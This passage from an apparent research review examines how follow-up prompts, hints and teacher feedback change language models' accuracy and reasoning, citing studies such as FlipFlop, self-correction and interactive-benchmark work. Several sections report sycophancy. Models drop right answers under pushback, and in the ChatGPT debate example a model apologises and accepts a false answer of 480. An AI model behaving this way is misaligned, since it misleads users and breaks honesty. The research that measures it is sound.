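| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "Are you sure?" | 41.4% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "You are wrong" | 41.0% | 29.1% |

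The last column gives the worst of nine turns, so it would be somewhat lower than the first even if accuracy only fluctuated randomly. He and colleagues repeated 500 of the questions to Gemini nine times without any follow-up message to measure this fluctuation. Accuracy varied by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. The falls after "Think again" are clearly larger, but the 5-point falls after "Are you sure?" are not far above that range. He and colleagues did not calculate error bars.

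They also tested two stronger models, this time asking them to reason step by step and including a reworded question in each follow-up. With "Think again", Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 81.6% to a low of 72.5% on MathQA. GPT-4o fell from 88.6% to 86.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. So step-by-step reasoning does not by itself prevent the decline, although GPT-4o's was small.

Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. On its multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained roughly 2 points under all three follow-ups, including "You are wrong". He and colleagues explain this with a model that has two probabilities: *p*, the chance that a right answer becomes wrong at the next turn, and *q*, the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If accuracy is *A*, the accuracy at the next turn is

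*A*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *A*)*q*.

If each follow-up turns a fraction *p* of right answers wrong and a fraction *q* of wrong answers right, accuracy settles over many turns at *q*/(*p* + *q*), whatever the starting point. Suppose *p* is 10% and *q* is 5%. An accuracy of 90% would fall to 81.5% after one follow-up, while an accuracy of 10% would rise to 13.5%. Both cases have the same *p* and *q*, but the first starts with many more right answers to lose.

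Random switching between options can therefore by itself raise accuracy on very hard multiple-choice questions, without improving reasoning. Llama also had few right answers to lose in the twelve-turn experiment, but random switching is a poor explanation for its gain because a guess at an open-ended olympiad problem is unlikely to be correct.

The same arithmetic helps explain an earlier, better-known result. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) introduced the FlipFlop experiment, in which a model classifies something, is challenged on its answer, and then confirms or changes it. If its final choice is unclear, a third message prompts the model to state it. Across ten models, seven tasks and five challenges, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

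That average includes both neutral follow-ups and ones that dispute the answer. The neutral "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered it by 7.2. Disputing the answer with "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9 points, and claiming that a teacher had called the answer wrong lowered it by nearly the same amount.

In every model, wrong answers were more likely to change than right ones, so the changes were not random. Accuracy still fell because there were more right answers to change. GPT-4, for example, started at 88.4% accuracy. It changed 10.4% of its right answers, which lowered its accuracy by about 9 points. It also changed 30.3% of its wrong answers, but only 11.6% of its answers were wrong, so these changes could raise accuracy by at most 3.5 points. Laban and colleagues also excluded any combination of model and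 task with initial accuracy less than 5 points above chance. That was reasonable for measuring harm, but it removed the cases most likely to show a gain.

The experiment also gave the models little opportunity to reason. The typical first reply was 10 words long and the typical reply to the challenge was 36, with a limit of about 200 tokens. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that whether a model gives in to pushback or corrects itself depends on the length of its reply. In one test, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. They then used the same probe to predict which right answers it would abandon.

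When replies were limited to 96 tokens, the probe did better than chance in all three models. A shared tendency to change the answer therefore seems to explain some of the corrections and some of the mistakes. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the probe no longer worked in one of them, Qwen3-4B. The model's internal state was the same at the point where the probe read it, so the difference came from what the model did once it had space to reason. Short-reply experiments such as FlipFlop may therefore measure how firmly a model holds to an answer more than how well it can check one.

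### Asking a model to find its own mistakes

A more demanding neutral follow-up asks the model to review its work before answering again. Several research groups had reported in 2023 that this improved reasoning, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the gains depended on outside help. In their tests, the model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with that review in its context. They scored the accuracy of the answers but not the quality of the reviews or arguments.

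On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy barely changed on GSM8K, but it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. The size of the drop also depended on the wording of the review request. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 91.5% to 88.0% when it was asked to "report any serious problems you find". It fell only to 91.0%, a difference of one problem out of 200, when the model was asked to verify whether its answer was correct and explain.

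Some earlier studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so they asked the model to reconsider only its wrong answers. When Huang and colleagues copied this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. The rule prevents right answers from becoming wrong, and on a multiple-choice question it also gives the model another guess after a wrong one. Because the request to try again comes only after wrong answers, it is a hint that the last answer was wrong, even if the wording is neutral.

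Huang and colleagues also found that follow-ups can appear to help because the first prompt was vague. In a writing task from an earlier study, the follow-up spelled out requirements that the original request had left unclear. When the first prompt stated those requirements, the model scored 81.8 without a follow-up, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. This fits Akimitsu's finding that asking for an explanation helps when the request is part of the first prompt. A fair test of a follow-up has to compare it with a single prompt that contains the same instructions.

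### Comparing follow-ups with fresh attempts

A test of these follow-ups also has to allow for the extra attempts they give the model. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) show why in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, using 100 graph-colouring problems. GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. A program can fully check a proposed colouring, so the study measured right answers, not the written arguments for them.

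GPT-4 solved 16 of the 100 problems in one attempt. When Stechly and colleagues let it criticize and revise its own colourings for up to 15 rounds, it finished with one right answer. It produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the runs but never identified one as correct. In 39 of those runs, it reported a conflict that didn't exist and changed the colouring. In a separate test, GPT-4 accepted only 2 of 100 correct colourings.

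When a program did the checking and stopped at the first correct colouring, the success rate rose to about 40%. It made no significant difference whether the program listed every conflict, listed one, or reported only that the colouring was wrong. Stechly and colleagues then drew 15 separate answers to each original problem, with no feedback, and counted a problem as solved if any of them was correct. This also gave a success rate of 40%. The extra attempts and the checking program could account for the whole gain, and there was no sign that the criticism itself improved GPT-4's answers.

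Researchers have to run this baseline because they can't calculate it from the success rate of one attempt. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 16% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve about 93% of the problems (1 − 0.84¹⁵). They actually solved 40%, because fresh attempts at a hard problem tend to fail again.

Counting a problem as solved if any answer is correct makes sense when something can identify the correct answer, as the colouring program could. If the user has no checker, a majority vote among the fresh answers is a fairer baseline. Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with debate, in which copies of a model read and respond to each other's answers. With nine responses per problem, GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K by debate and 88.2% by majority vote, compared with 76.7% for a single response.

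*Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared eight turns with eight separate attempts on GSM8K. After each wrong answer, a message told the model that its response was incorrect or in the wrong form and asked it to reflect and try again. A small model with ordinary single-turn training did about equally well both ways, so seeing its previous mistakes seemed to add little. But the researchers say they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero during testing. If this applied to the eight separate attempts, they would have been almost identical and little better than one attempt as a baseline.

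Resampling also works differently with reasoning models. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning trace users can switch on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, which matters because a majority vote can't remove a mistake that most attempts share. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance of a match was 51% with reasoning and 38% without.

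However, with reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right also fell by a factor of 2.7. On the same 500 problems, taking a vote among eight attempts instead of relying on one removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, both with and without reasoning. Fresh attempts are therefore still worth comparing with follow-ups. But when a reasoning model keeps making the same mistake, a follow-up that pushes it toward a different approach might work better than asking again from scratch.

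These comparisons all measure accuracy. A majority vote selects an answer, and the arguments behind the winning votes may differ or be faulty. To find out whether follow-ups improve reasoning more than fresh attempts do, researchers would also have to grade the arguments in the fresh attempts, which none of these studies did.

### What reasoning models and training have changed

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its reasoning doesn't give the correct answer in the first place. Reasoning models come closer to doing so, because they correct some of their errors before they reply. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow an explicit error from those that begin with a suspicion, when the trace shows no visible error. The second kind made up 22% to 35% of self-corrections in reasoning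 models and was rare in other models. Many suspicions were unfounded, but some exposed errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The 2023 results don't show that current models can't correct themselves. A reasoning model may already have checked its work before answering, so a request to "check your work" may only repeat that step. Accuracy after such a follow-up could stay the same either because the model can't find its mistakes or because it has already found the ones it can.

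Training for single-shot questions may even make models worse at revising. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model with reinforcement learning, giving it one attempt per problem and rewarding correct answers. When the trained model failed a problem five times in a row, all five answers were identical in about 70% of cases. Other models also gave fewer distinct answers after this kind of training. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of new answers fell from 38% to 15%.

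The researchers then trained models over five turns, adding "try again" after each wrong answer and ending the exchange after a right one. They report success rates up to 14% higher than with single-turn training. A model with 3 billion parameters solved 88.5% of mathematics problems within five turns, up from 79.7%. The message itself seems to have helped, since training and testing with it produced a peak success rate more than 8% higher than with a blank message.

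As in the experiments that used an answer key, "try again" told the model that its answer was wrong, and a problem counted as solved if any of the five answers was right. The gain therefore shows that models can learn to make use of being told they were wrong, but not that they can judge for themselves whether to keep an answer, which a neutral follow-up requires. The researchers also didn't grade the arguments, so a model could have improved by learning to try different answers.

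Liu, Song and colleagues got less favourable results from similar training. Multi-turn training gave no clear advantage when the model had eight turns to answer, and usually made it worse when it had only one. The two studies used different problems and rewards, and GSM8K may be too easy to leave much room for improvement. An ideal model that can see its failed attempts should be able to do at least as well as one that starts afresh, since it could ignore them, but a real model may repeat its earlier answer or abandon a good one.

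Training can also make models less likely to abandon right answers. Laban and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on artificial FlipFlop conversations and reduced its loss of accuracy by 60%. The "try again" training instead taught models to change their answers. With ordinary users, a model needs to keep right answers and change wrong ones without being told which are right.

Even when revision helps, the benefit may come early. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes a method for redirecting a model's reasoning by inserting a new turn. On two small Qwen3 models, the first correction brought most of the improvement in accuracy. When the method accepted a new solution only if an automatic score rose, second and third rounds added nothing. Similarly, in *LUCID* (2026), a model grading reasoning steps gained one percentage point from reconsidering once and nothing from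 reconsidering again. The late gains in the twelve-turn experiment are unusual by comparison, which is another reason to repeat it with the problem in view and a check on the grader.

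## Follow-ups that carry hints, checks or corrections

An informative follow-up helps the model find its mistake, while a neutral one leaves the model to find it alone. In the violin problem, a user could locate the faulty step ("your argument is about a₂, but the question is about f₂"), rule out a line of reasoning ("the amplitude doesn't settle this"), or supply a missing fact ("added mass lowers a resonance frequency"). The model still has to find the physics after the first hint, but after the last it can give a sound argument by copying the hint into its answer. An improvement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the hint contained.

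### Checking one claim at a time

Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, let models check parts of their reasoning while solving hard mathematics problems. They call the setting an interactive proof, after a theory in which a verifier questions a prover, but here the model under test asks the questions. Another language model, Grok-4.1-fast, acts as judge and holds a worked solution. An exchange goes as follows:

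1. The model receives a problem and has 20 rounds to solve it.
2. In each round, it either asks whether one intermediate claim is true, such as a lemma or an equation, or submits a final solution.
3. The judge answers a question with only "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". "Both" means that the question mixes true and false parts.
4. The judge answers a submission with "correct" or "incorrect". After an incorrect one, the model can carry on if it has rounds left.

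Experts chose the test's 52 problems from the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Grok-4.1-fast, which was also the judge, solved 76.9% of them, GPT-5-mini 73.1%, DeepSeek-v3.2 48.1%, Qwen3-max 46.2% and Kimi-k2 34.6%.

Yue and colleagues compared these results with a resampling baseline. They gave each model the number of full attempts whose total length in tokens came closest to that of an average exchange, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Qwen3-max got eight attempts, GPT-5-mini two and Grok one. Accuracy was roughly 20% to 50% lower with repeated attempts than with the judge.

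The amounts of computation may be less equal than they look. The token count leaves out the judge's tokens and puts a full attempt by Grok at about 209 tokens. That is very short for problems this hard, so the count may also omit reasoning that the model doesn't display. More importantly, the baseline controls for the amount of computation but not for information, because the judge had the solution and fresh attempts don't give the model access to it. A judge without the solution would have been a useful second control.

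DeepSeek's accuracy also depended on which judge Yue and colleagues used, ranging from 34.6% to 48.1%, a difference of seven problems. The stronger players still stayed ahead.

They scored only the final answers. They argue that the exchanges also test whether a model can break a problem into checkable claims and change course after an error. But any gain in soundness can only be inferred from the set-up, and one of their own examples shows why that is risky.

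The problem starts with a list of *n* different whole numbers between −*k* and *k*, where *n* is odd and greater than 1. Each day, you replace two of the numbers, *x* and *y*, with *x* + *y* and −(*x* + *y*). For how many starting lists is it impossible to have only zeros after *n* days? The model asked six questions. The judge said no to four proposed rules, and yes when the model asked whether a list of all positive numbers could never become all zeros. The model then asked whether a list can become all zeros exactly when it contains 0 or a pair of opposite numbers, and the judge said yes. That rule makes the count easy. Each impossible list has *n* different sizes from 1 to *k* and a sign for each, so there are C(*k*, *n*) × 2ⁿ such lists, where C(*k*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* things from *k*.

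The judge marked this correct, but the hard part of the problem is to prove that rule. The reference solution tracks the number of zeros minus a measure of how far the list is from being made up of opposite pairs. This quantity must rise by 2*n* in *n* days and can rise by at most 2 a day, so it must rise by exactly 2 every day. A day with a rise of 2 never changes whether the number of zeros is odd or even, but that number has to go from 0 to *n*, which is odd. The model gave no such argument and wrote that the judge's feedback "suggests the exact structural criterion". It had found the rule itself, which takes some insight, but it relied on the judge's "yes" instead of proving the rule, so its argument is unsound by the definition used here, even though its answer is right.

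### How much a yes-or-no reply can give away

The same example raises the main objection to this kind of experiment, which is that the questioner may give the answer away. A yes-or-no reply can give away at most one bit of information. A series of *n* such replies has 2ⁿ possible patterns, so it can single out one of at most 2ⁿ candidates.

Ten yes-or-no replies are enough to identify one of 1,024 candidate answers, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Suppose the answer is a whole number from 0 to 1,023. The model's first question is whether the number is at least 512, and each later question splits the remaining range in half, so the candidates fall from 1,024 to 512, then 256, and eventually 1. A model that had no information about the problem would go from a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right to certainty, without doing any mathematics.

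With four possible replies, each reply carries up to two bits, so five replies could separate 1,024 candidates (4⁵). Nineteen questions followed by a submission could in principle separate 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion.

Real exchanges carry much less information. A reply gives a full bit only if "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. If the model proposes claims that are false 90% of the time, each reply carries about 0.47 bits on average. The model also needs candidates to choose from, and when the answer is a formula, producing the right candidate can be most of the difficulty. Yue and colleagues restrict the replies to limit leakage and allow questions only about intermediate claims. But a claim such as "the answer is divisible by 4" can look like an intermediate step, so restricting replies to a four-word vocabulary does not by itself prevent a search for the answer.

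### Teachers who know the answer

A hint written in ordinary sentences has no such limit, since one sentence can contain the whole answer. Researchers who use written hints therefore have to tell the teacher not to reveal the answer and then check whether it did.

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) tested three Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 on four hard sets of tasks: HardMath2 (applied mathematics), ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), Codeforces (competitive programming) and BIG-Bench Extra Hard. After each wrong answer, a teacher model with information the tested model lacked, such as the reference solution, explained the mistake, and the tested model tried again. GPT-5 improved more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on HardMath2, where their initial scores were almost the same. But all four models still left many problems unsolved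 after several rounds of help.

Klissarov and colleagues checked whether the hints gave away the answer by searching each hint for it and by asking a language model whether the hint revealed the solution. These checks flagged 0.3% of cases on average, far too few to explain the differences between models.

However, the figure depends on what counts as a leak. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) counts only hints that helped and contained the exact final answer. It found almost no leaks in most languages, but more than 2% in Thai and Swahili. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) is stricter and also counts stating part of the answer, a near-equivalent form, or a key intermediate result the student was supposed to derive. It doesn't count confirming something the student has already produced, so the judge's "yes" in the list problem would not be a leak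 even under this rule.

An example from Klissarov and colleagues may fall between the two tests. The problem is to find how the solution of an equation behaves at large *x* − *t*, and the accepted answer is 1 + 1/√(*x* − *t*). The model's successful attempt cites a hint for the idea that the solution tends to 1. Unless the full question had already stated this limit, the hint supplied the first term of the answer, which a search for the complete answer would have missed.

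Teachers can also be wrong. Klissarov and colleagues argue that models often fail to take in feedback, and they show Gemini 2.5 Flash repeating its answers despite detailed corrections. In one of these cases, the model had good reason to. The task was to find a formula that approximates the solution of

ε*y*″ + *xy*′ + *xy* = *x*, with *y*(−1) = 1 and *y*(1) = 2,

to leading order everywhere between −1 and 1, as ε shrinks to zero. The solution is close to 1 when *x* is negative, changes rapidly around zero, and then follows 1 + *e*^(1−*x*). The model answered

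1 + (*e*/2)(1 + erf(*x*/√(2ε))) + *H*(*x*)(*e*^(1−*x*) − *e*),

where erf is a smooth S-shaped function and *H* is a step from 0 to 1 at *x* = 0. The teacher rejected this, and the model kept it. Another version of Flash, which the researchers had trained to use feedback, started with the same formula. When the teacher called the step function a mistake, it switched to the accepted answer,

1 + ½(1 + erf(*x*/√(2ε)))*e*^(1−*x*).

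But both formulas are correct to leading order, because their difference is largest near *x* = 0 and shrinks in proportion to √ε. The trained model replaced one correct answer with another that matched the key, and this counted as learning in the experiment. Klissarov and colleagues themselves ask whether such training might encourage sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user regardless of the merits.

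Their wider results still hold despite this one example. After training on mathematics dialogues alone, Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2 with a teacher's help. On Linguini, a set of language puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, its score with a teacher rose from 42% to 56%, while ordinary single-turn training left it at about 42%. But all these scores measure only correct answers, and the example shows that a more responsive model can score higher without reasoning better.

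### Five questions to a tutor

In *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the student model chose what to ask. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, served as students and could ask five questions of a teacher, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, which was told not to give the correct answer directly. The researchers selected problems that the teacher could solve and the student usually could not. After each reply, they sampled five answers from the student and counted the problem as solved if any was right.

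On school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 10.3% before its first question to 95.5% after its fifth, and Mistral's rose from 12.1% to 90.6%. The starting scores are artificially low because the researchers asked the student model for only the final number when they tested it, so it had no room to work the problem out before its first question. During the conversation, it could write out its reasoning in its questions.

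Ambati and colleagues found strong evidence for this explanation when they changed the teacher. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B improved almost as much when taught by a copy of itself as when taught by the 72-billion-parameter model. They concluded that most of the benefit came from reasoning step by step in a conversation rather than from the teacher's knowledge. A single prompt that asked for written reasoning might have produced much of the same gain, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The teacher mattered more in programming, where teachers with 32 and 72 billion parameters raised the student's score by about 0.3 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, while smaller ones lowered it.

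The students could also get the answer piece by piece through their questions. One problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week. In one exchange, the student proposed 3 × 2 × 2 for the weekly total and asked the teacher to confirm it. If the teacher says yes, the student only has to multiply by 52. Ambati and colleagues do not report checking whether the teacher's replies gave away answers.

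They also trained students to ask better questions, by rewarding whichever question most often led to a correct answer. With feedback on a first attempt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.2% after one question, and training on questions proposed by a stronger model raised this to 78.0%. But the reward does not distinguish a question that clarifies the problem from one that gets the teacher to do the next step.

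The researchers also tried to measure reasoning. They gave Qwen2.5-72B the correct solution and had it rate the student's progress from 0 to 1 at each turn, with instructions not to give full marks for a right answer with missing or faulty reasoning. Progress was higher under the better questioning methods, which suggests that the students did more than collect answers. But the rating applied to the reasoning in the student's questions, not to a complete solution, and an average rating does not show how many arguments became sound.

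### Hints that supply missing facts

In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (AAAI 2026), Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues used an interviewer model to help the tested model correct its code. The interviewer has the reference solution to each programming task, runs the tested model's code, and is meant to give the smallest hints needed to fix it. Each of the 55 tasks consists of separate requirements, some of which depend on others. For instance, a program that classifies tweets by sentiment has to load the data before it can clean them or train a classifier. The score is the share of requirements that the program meets.

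With GPT-4.1-mini as interviewer, o4-mini's average score rose from about 51% to 59%, the highest of the five models. But GPT-4.1-mini itself got worse when it received hints. All five models improved most on requirements that involved datasets or the programming environment, where a model may simply not know a file's name or location.

A hint can leave the tested model little to work out. In one case, the model had not loaded a required set of Amazon reviews. The interviewer told it which function to use, the dataset's exact name, the configuration to select and the file in which to put the code, "as shown in the reference solution". The model could not have worked out the dataset's name by reasoning, so this repair isn't evidence of a hidden ability to reason. It does show that a program can fail because the model lacks one fact, and that a single-shot score doesn't distinguish this from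 a failure of reasoning.

Rontogiannis and colleagues asked experts to rate 100 hints, which scored an average of 4.32 out of 5. The ratings measured the hints' quality but not whether they gave away the fix, and a hint that did so might well get a high rating. The researchers acknowledge that overly specific hints can reveal solutions and vague ones may not help.

### Editing the faulty step

A user who finds a mistake can also correct it directly in the model's text. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, built a system for this because models often repeat a mistake after acknowledging it. The user edits the faulty step, and a program highlights the edit, shortens the steps before it, hides their numbers, and removes everything after it except headings. A second model condenses the result into a short guide. The first model then answers the original question again with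 this guide but without the earlier conversation. The aim is to keep the model from continuing its earlier reasoning.

This experiment comes closest in this section to measuring the soundness rate, because a response passes only if both the answer and the reasoning are fully correct. On STEM20K, a set of 20,000 difficult science and mathematics questions, 54.2% of first responses passed. After one correction, the pass rate was 65.2% if the correction was an ordinary message and 74.9% if it was an edit. After four corrections, the rates were 80.4% with messages and 86.7% with edits.

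So the share of problems with both a right answer and correct reasoning rose. Zhou and colleagues don't report accuracy separately, so we can't tell how often the corrections repaired a faulty argument behind a right answer. They also counted a question as passed if the model succeeded in either of two runs, which raises every method's score. Most of the "users" were played by a language model that had the reference solution and also judged the results. In a check on 400 questions, it caught about 90% to 96% of the errors that people had confirmed, but that doesn't show how well it catches bad reasoning that ends in the right answer.

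One of their examples suggests that this could be a problem. A multiple-choice question includes a graph of voltage against current for two batteries. The model answered that line 1 was steeper and that battery 1 therefore had the larger internal resistance. The simulated user replied that a steeper line means a smaller resistance, and added that the voltage of source 2 would change more, which is almost word for word the correct option, D. The model then used this rule and chose D.

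The rule is false when voltage is on the vertical axis. A battery's voltage is *U* = *E* − *Ir*, where *E* is its voltage with no current, *I* is the current and *r* is the internal resistance, so a steeper line means a larger *r*. The original mistake was more likely in reading the graph. In the version with an edited solution, the model said that line 1 was *less* steep, applied the usual rule, and also chose D. Both solutions give the right answer, but they contradict each other about the graph, so at least one is unsound.

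In another example, the feedback caused an error. A point at (−3, 4) had to move to the opposite side of the origin at half the distance, which puts it at (3/2, −2). The simulated user told the model to change the sign of the second coordinate only. The model did so and got (−3/2, −2), and the user then told it to change the other sign too. The model followed both corrections, which is stronger evidence that it complies with feedback than that it understands the geometry.

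### Using a correction and reasoning without one

A model that improves after a hint shows that it can use the hint. To find out whether it could have reasoned soundly alone, researchers have to remove the effects of extra attempts and outside information. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) compared these effects in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, using thirteen open models that each served as both student and teacher. Students had up to ten attempts, and the exchange ended after a correct answer. In the main experiments, the teacher did not have the solution. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over the first attempt, in percentage points.

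| Tasks | Retries without feedback | Feedback from the same model | Feedback from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retries alone produced about half of students' gain with the best teacher. A model's feedback to itself added only another 1.5 to 6 points, with the larger increases on Codeforces and ARC-AGI, where the teacher also saw test results or a report of errors in the grid. Good outside feedback added much more, even though the teacher did not have the answer and so could not leak it. The last column somewhat overstates the gain from outside feedback, because the researchers picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results.

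In further tests with four Gemma models, Cupiał and colleagues gave the teachers the answer. Accuracy after ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3% on Linguini and rose less on other tasks. They also had a language model check replies for leaks on Omni-MATH and Linguini, and calculated the share it flagged. But a student who fails nine times receives nine replies, and if each had, say, an independent 5% chance of leaking, about 37% of such students would see at least one leak (1 − 0.95⁹). The leak rate per reply can therefore understate the risk on the hardest problems, where hints matter most.

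Klissarov and colleagues offer better evidence about what a model can do without outside information. They trained a model on whole dialogues, so it learned to predict the teacher's comments as well as respond to them. The model then criticized and revised its own work without access to the solution, and it did better this way than with a teacher who had the solution. They again measured performance by right answers. But the model learned to correct itself by training on many corrections, so the result doesn't show that the original model could already do so.

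Another useful test is to change the numbers in a problem after a correction, so that a leaked answer no longer helps. When Zhou and colleagues put the final corrected reasoning in the prompt, the model answered the original question correctly 92.0% of the time and a version with different numbers 58.8% of the time. With the full conversation in the prompt instead, the figures were 61.3% and 27.2%. The model could often apply the corrected argument to a new case, so the correction had given it more than an answer. But the argument was still in the prompt, so the test does not show whether the model could have produced it without help.

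## Follow-ups that probe or dispute a right answer

A follow-up can test the reasoning behind a right answer. The questioner can ask the model to explain a step, apply the same idea to another problem, or defend the answer against an objection. A model that fails may have had a faulty argument all along, or it may have had a good one and dropped it to agree with the questioner. Most experiments of this kind can't separate the two cases.

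### Explaining a solution

In *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER* (2024), Kim, Suk and colleagues had GPT-4o interview six models, including another copy of GPT-4o. The interviewer first rewords a question from an existing test to make a memorized answer less useful. If the model's solution is wrong, the interviewer gives feedback without revealing the answer, and the model can revise twice. The interviewer then asks about the model's own solution. In mathematics, it usually asks for the reason behind one step, as in "How did you determine Jasmine's rate of water consumption per mile?"

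Follow-ups written in advance may not fit the model's previous reply. One existing benchmark asks for four headlines and then for changes to the second, but one model answered the first request with computer code, so there was no second headline to change. Across 80 conversations with GPT-4o, 54 of the interviewer's follow-ups depended on the previous reply, compared with 27 of the benchmark's. But the interviewer asks each model different questions, which makes follow-up scores hard to compare between models.

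Kim and colleagues scored whether each solution was correct, including its working. On reworded competition mathematics, GPT-3.5 met this standard on 8.2% of problems at its first attempt. On another 3% of problems, it reached the right answer with an error in the working. If both figures describe the same attempts, about 27% of its right answers had faulty working.

The second was accuracy on the follow-up questions. On the mathematics problems, the six models correctly answered 82% to 99% of follow-ups when they had solved the original problem, and 7% to 56% when they had failed it. The figures for failed problems may rest on few cases. GPT-4o's overall score implies that about 93% of its follow-ups came after solved problems, although it solved only 64% of the problems even with feedback.

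So these questions seldom exposed problems behind a right answer. But the model could see its own solution, and it can often explain a step by restating it. The interviewer also judged the replies, and when Kim and colleagues checked its judgments, only about 90% were right. They didn't grade whether the explanation made the original argument sounder. On a second set of reasoning problems, a small mathematics model answered 42% of follow-ups correctly after solving the problem and 41% after failing it, so its follow-up score was almost unrelated to whether it had solved the problem.

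### Stating a concept and using it

A harder test is to ask the model to use what it has just explained. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that we can trust exams for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and their own haikus wrong, so a correct definition is good evidence of understanding. They call a set of questions a keystone if only people who understand the concept can answer all of them correctly. A keystone is a valid test for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. A model that passes the keystone but gets the concept wrong elsewhere has what they call "potemkin" understanding.

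"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at writing an example of it, and equally often at editing one. The reported failure rate for classifying examples is 55%, but that rate is scaled so that random guessing scores 100%, and the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

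The argument depends on people doing better at these tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they don't report how often people fail the same tasks. Some of the tasks aren't easy, such as finding psychological biases in posts from an online forum.

They also checked whether models agree with themselves by having each model write an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. But a consistent model could still use concepts incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself about 2% of the time but failed 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks.

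A contradiction also doesn't show which of the two replies is wrong. In one example, Claude considered how two people were related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly called them third cousins, but disagreed with that answer when asked to grade it. The brothers' children are first cousins, the brothers' grandchildren are second cousins, and their great-grandchildren, including these two people, are third cousins.

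These results are weak evidence about whether the reasoning behind a right answer is sound, because the models first gave a definition, not an argument, and were then asked to write a poem, not to defend the definition. The results do show that a correct explanation doesn't reliably predict what a model can do next.

### Defending an answer in a debate

Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, tested right answers by disputing them. They used only problems that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, had solved correctly. A second copy of ChatGPT received a wrong solution and played a user who believed it. The two copies stated their solutions and argued for two more rounds, and the first copy failed if they agreed on a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues ran each debate twice, once with the first copy's solution first and once with the user's.

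ChatGPT failed at least one of the two debates on 42% of school arithmetic problems, 79% of PrOntoQA logic problems and 23% of common-sense questions. GPT-4 failed on 32%, 19% and 9%. In one problem, Greta has 12 + 6 + 48 = 66 brownies, guests eat 18, and ChatGPT correctly answered that 48 are left. The simulated user accepted this subtraction but objected that the question asks for *individual* brownies. It changed 66 to 660 and arrived at 480, and ChatGPT apologized and agreed.

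Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that really understands a solution should be able to defend it. But some of their results suggest that poor understanding was not the only reason ChatGPT gave in. When they had it judge the user's wrong solutions before the debate, it rejected 64% of those for arithmetic. It still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer on 37% of the problems where it had rejected the user's solution, only slightly below the overall rate.

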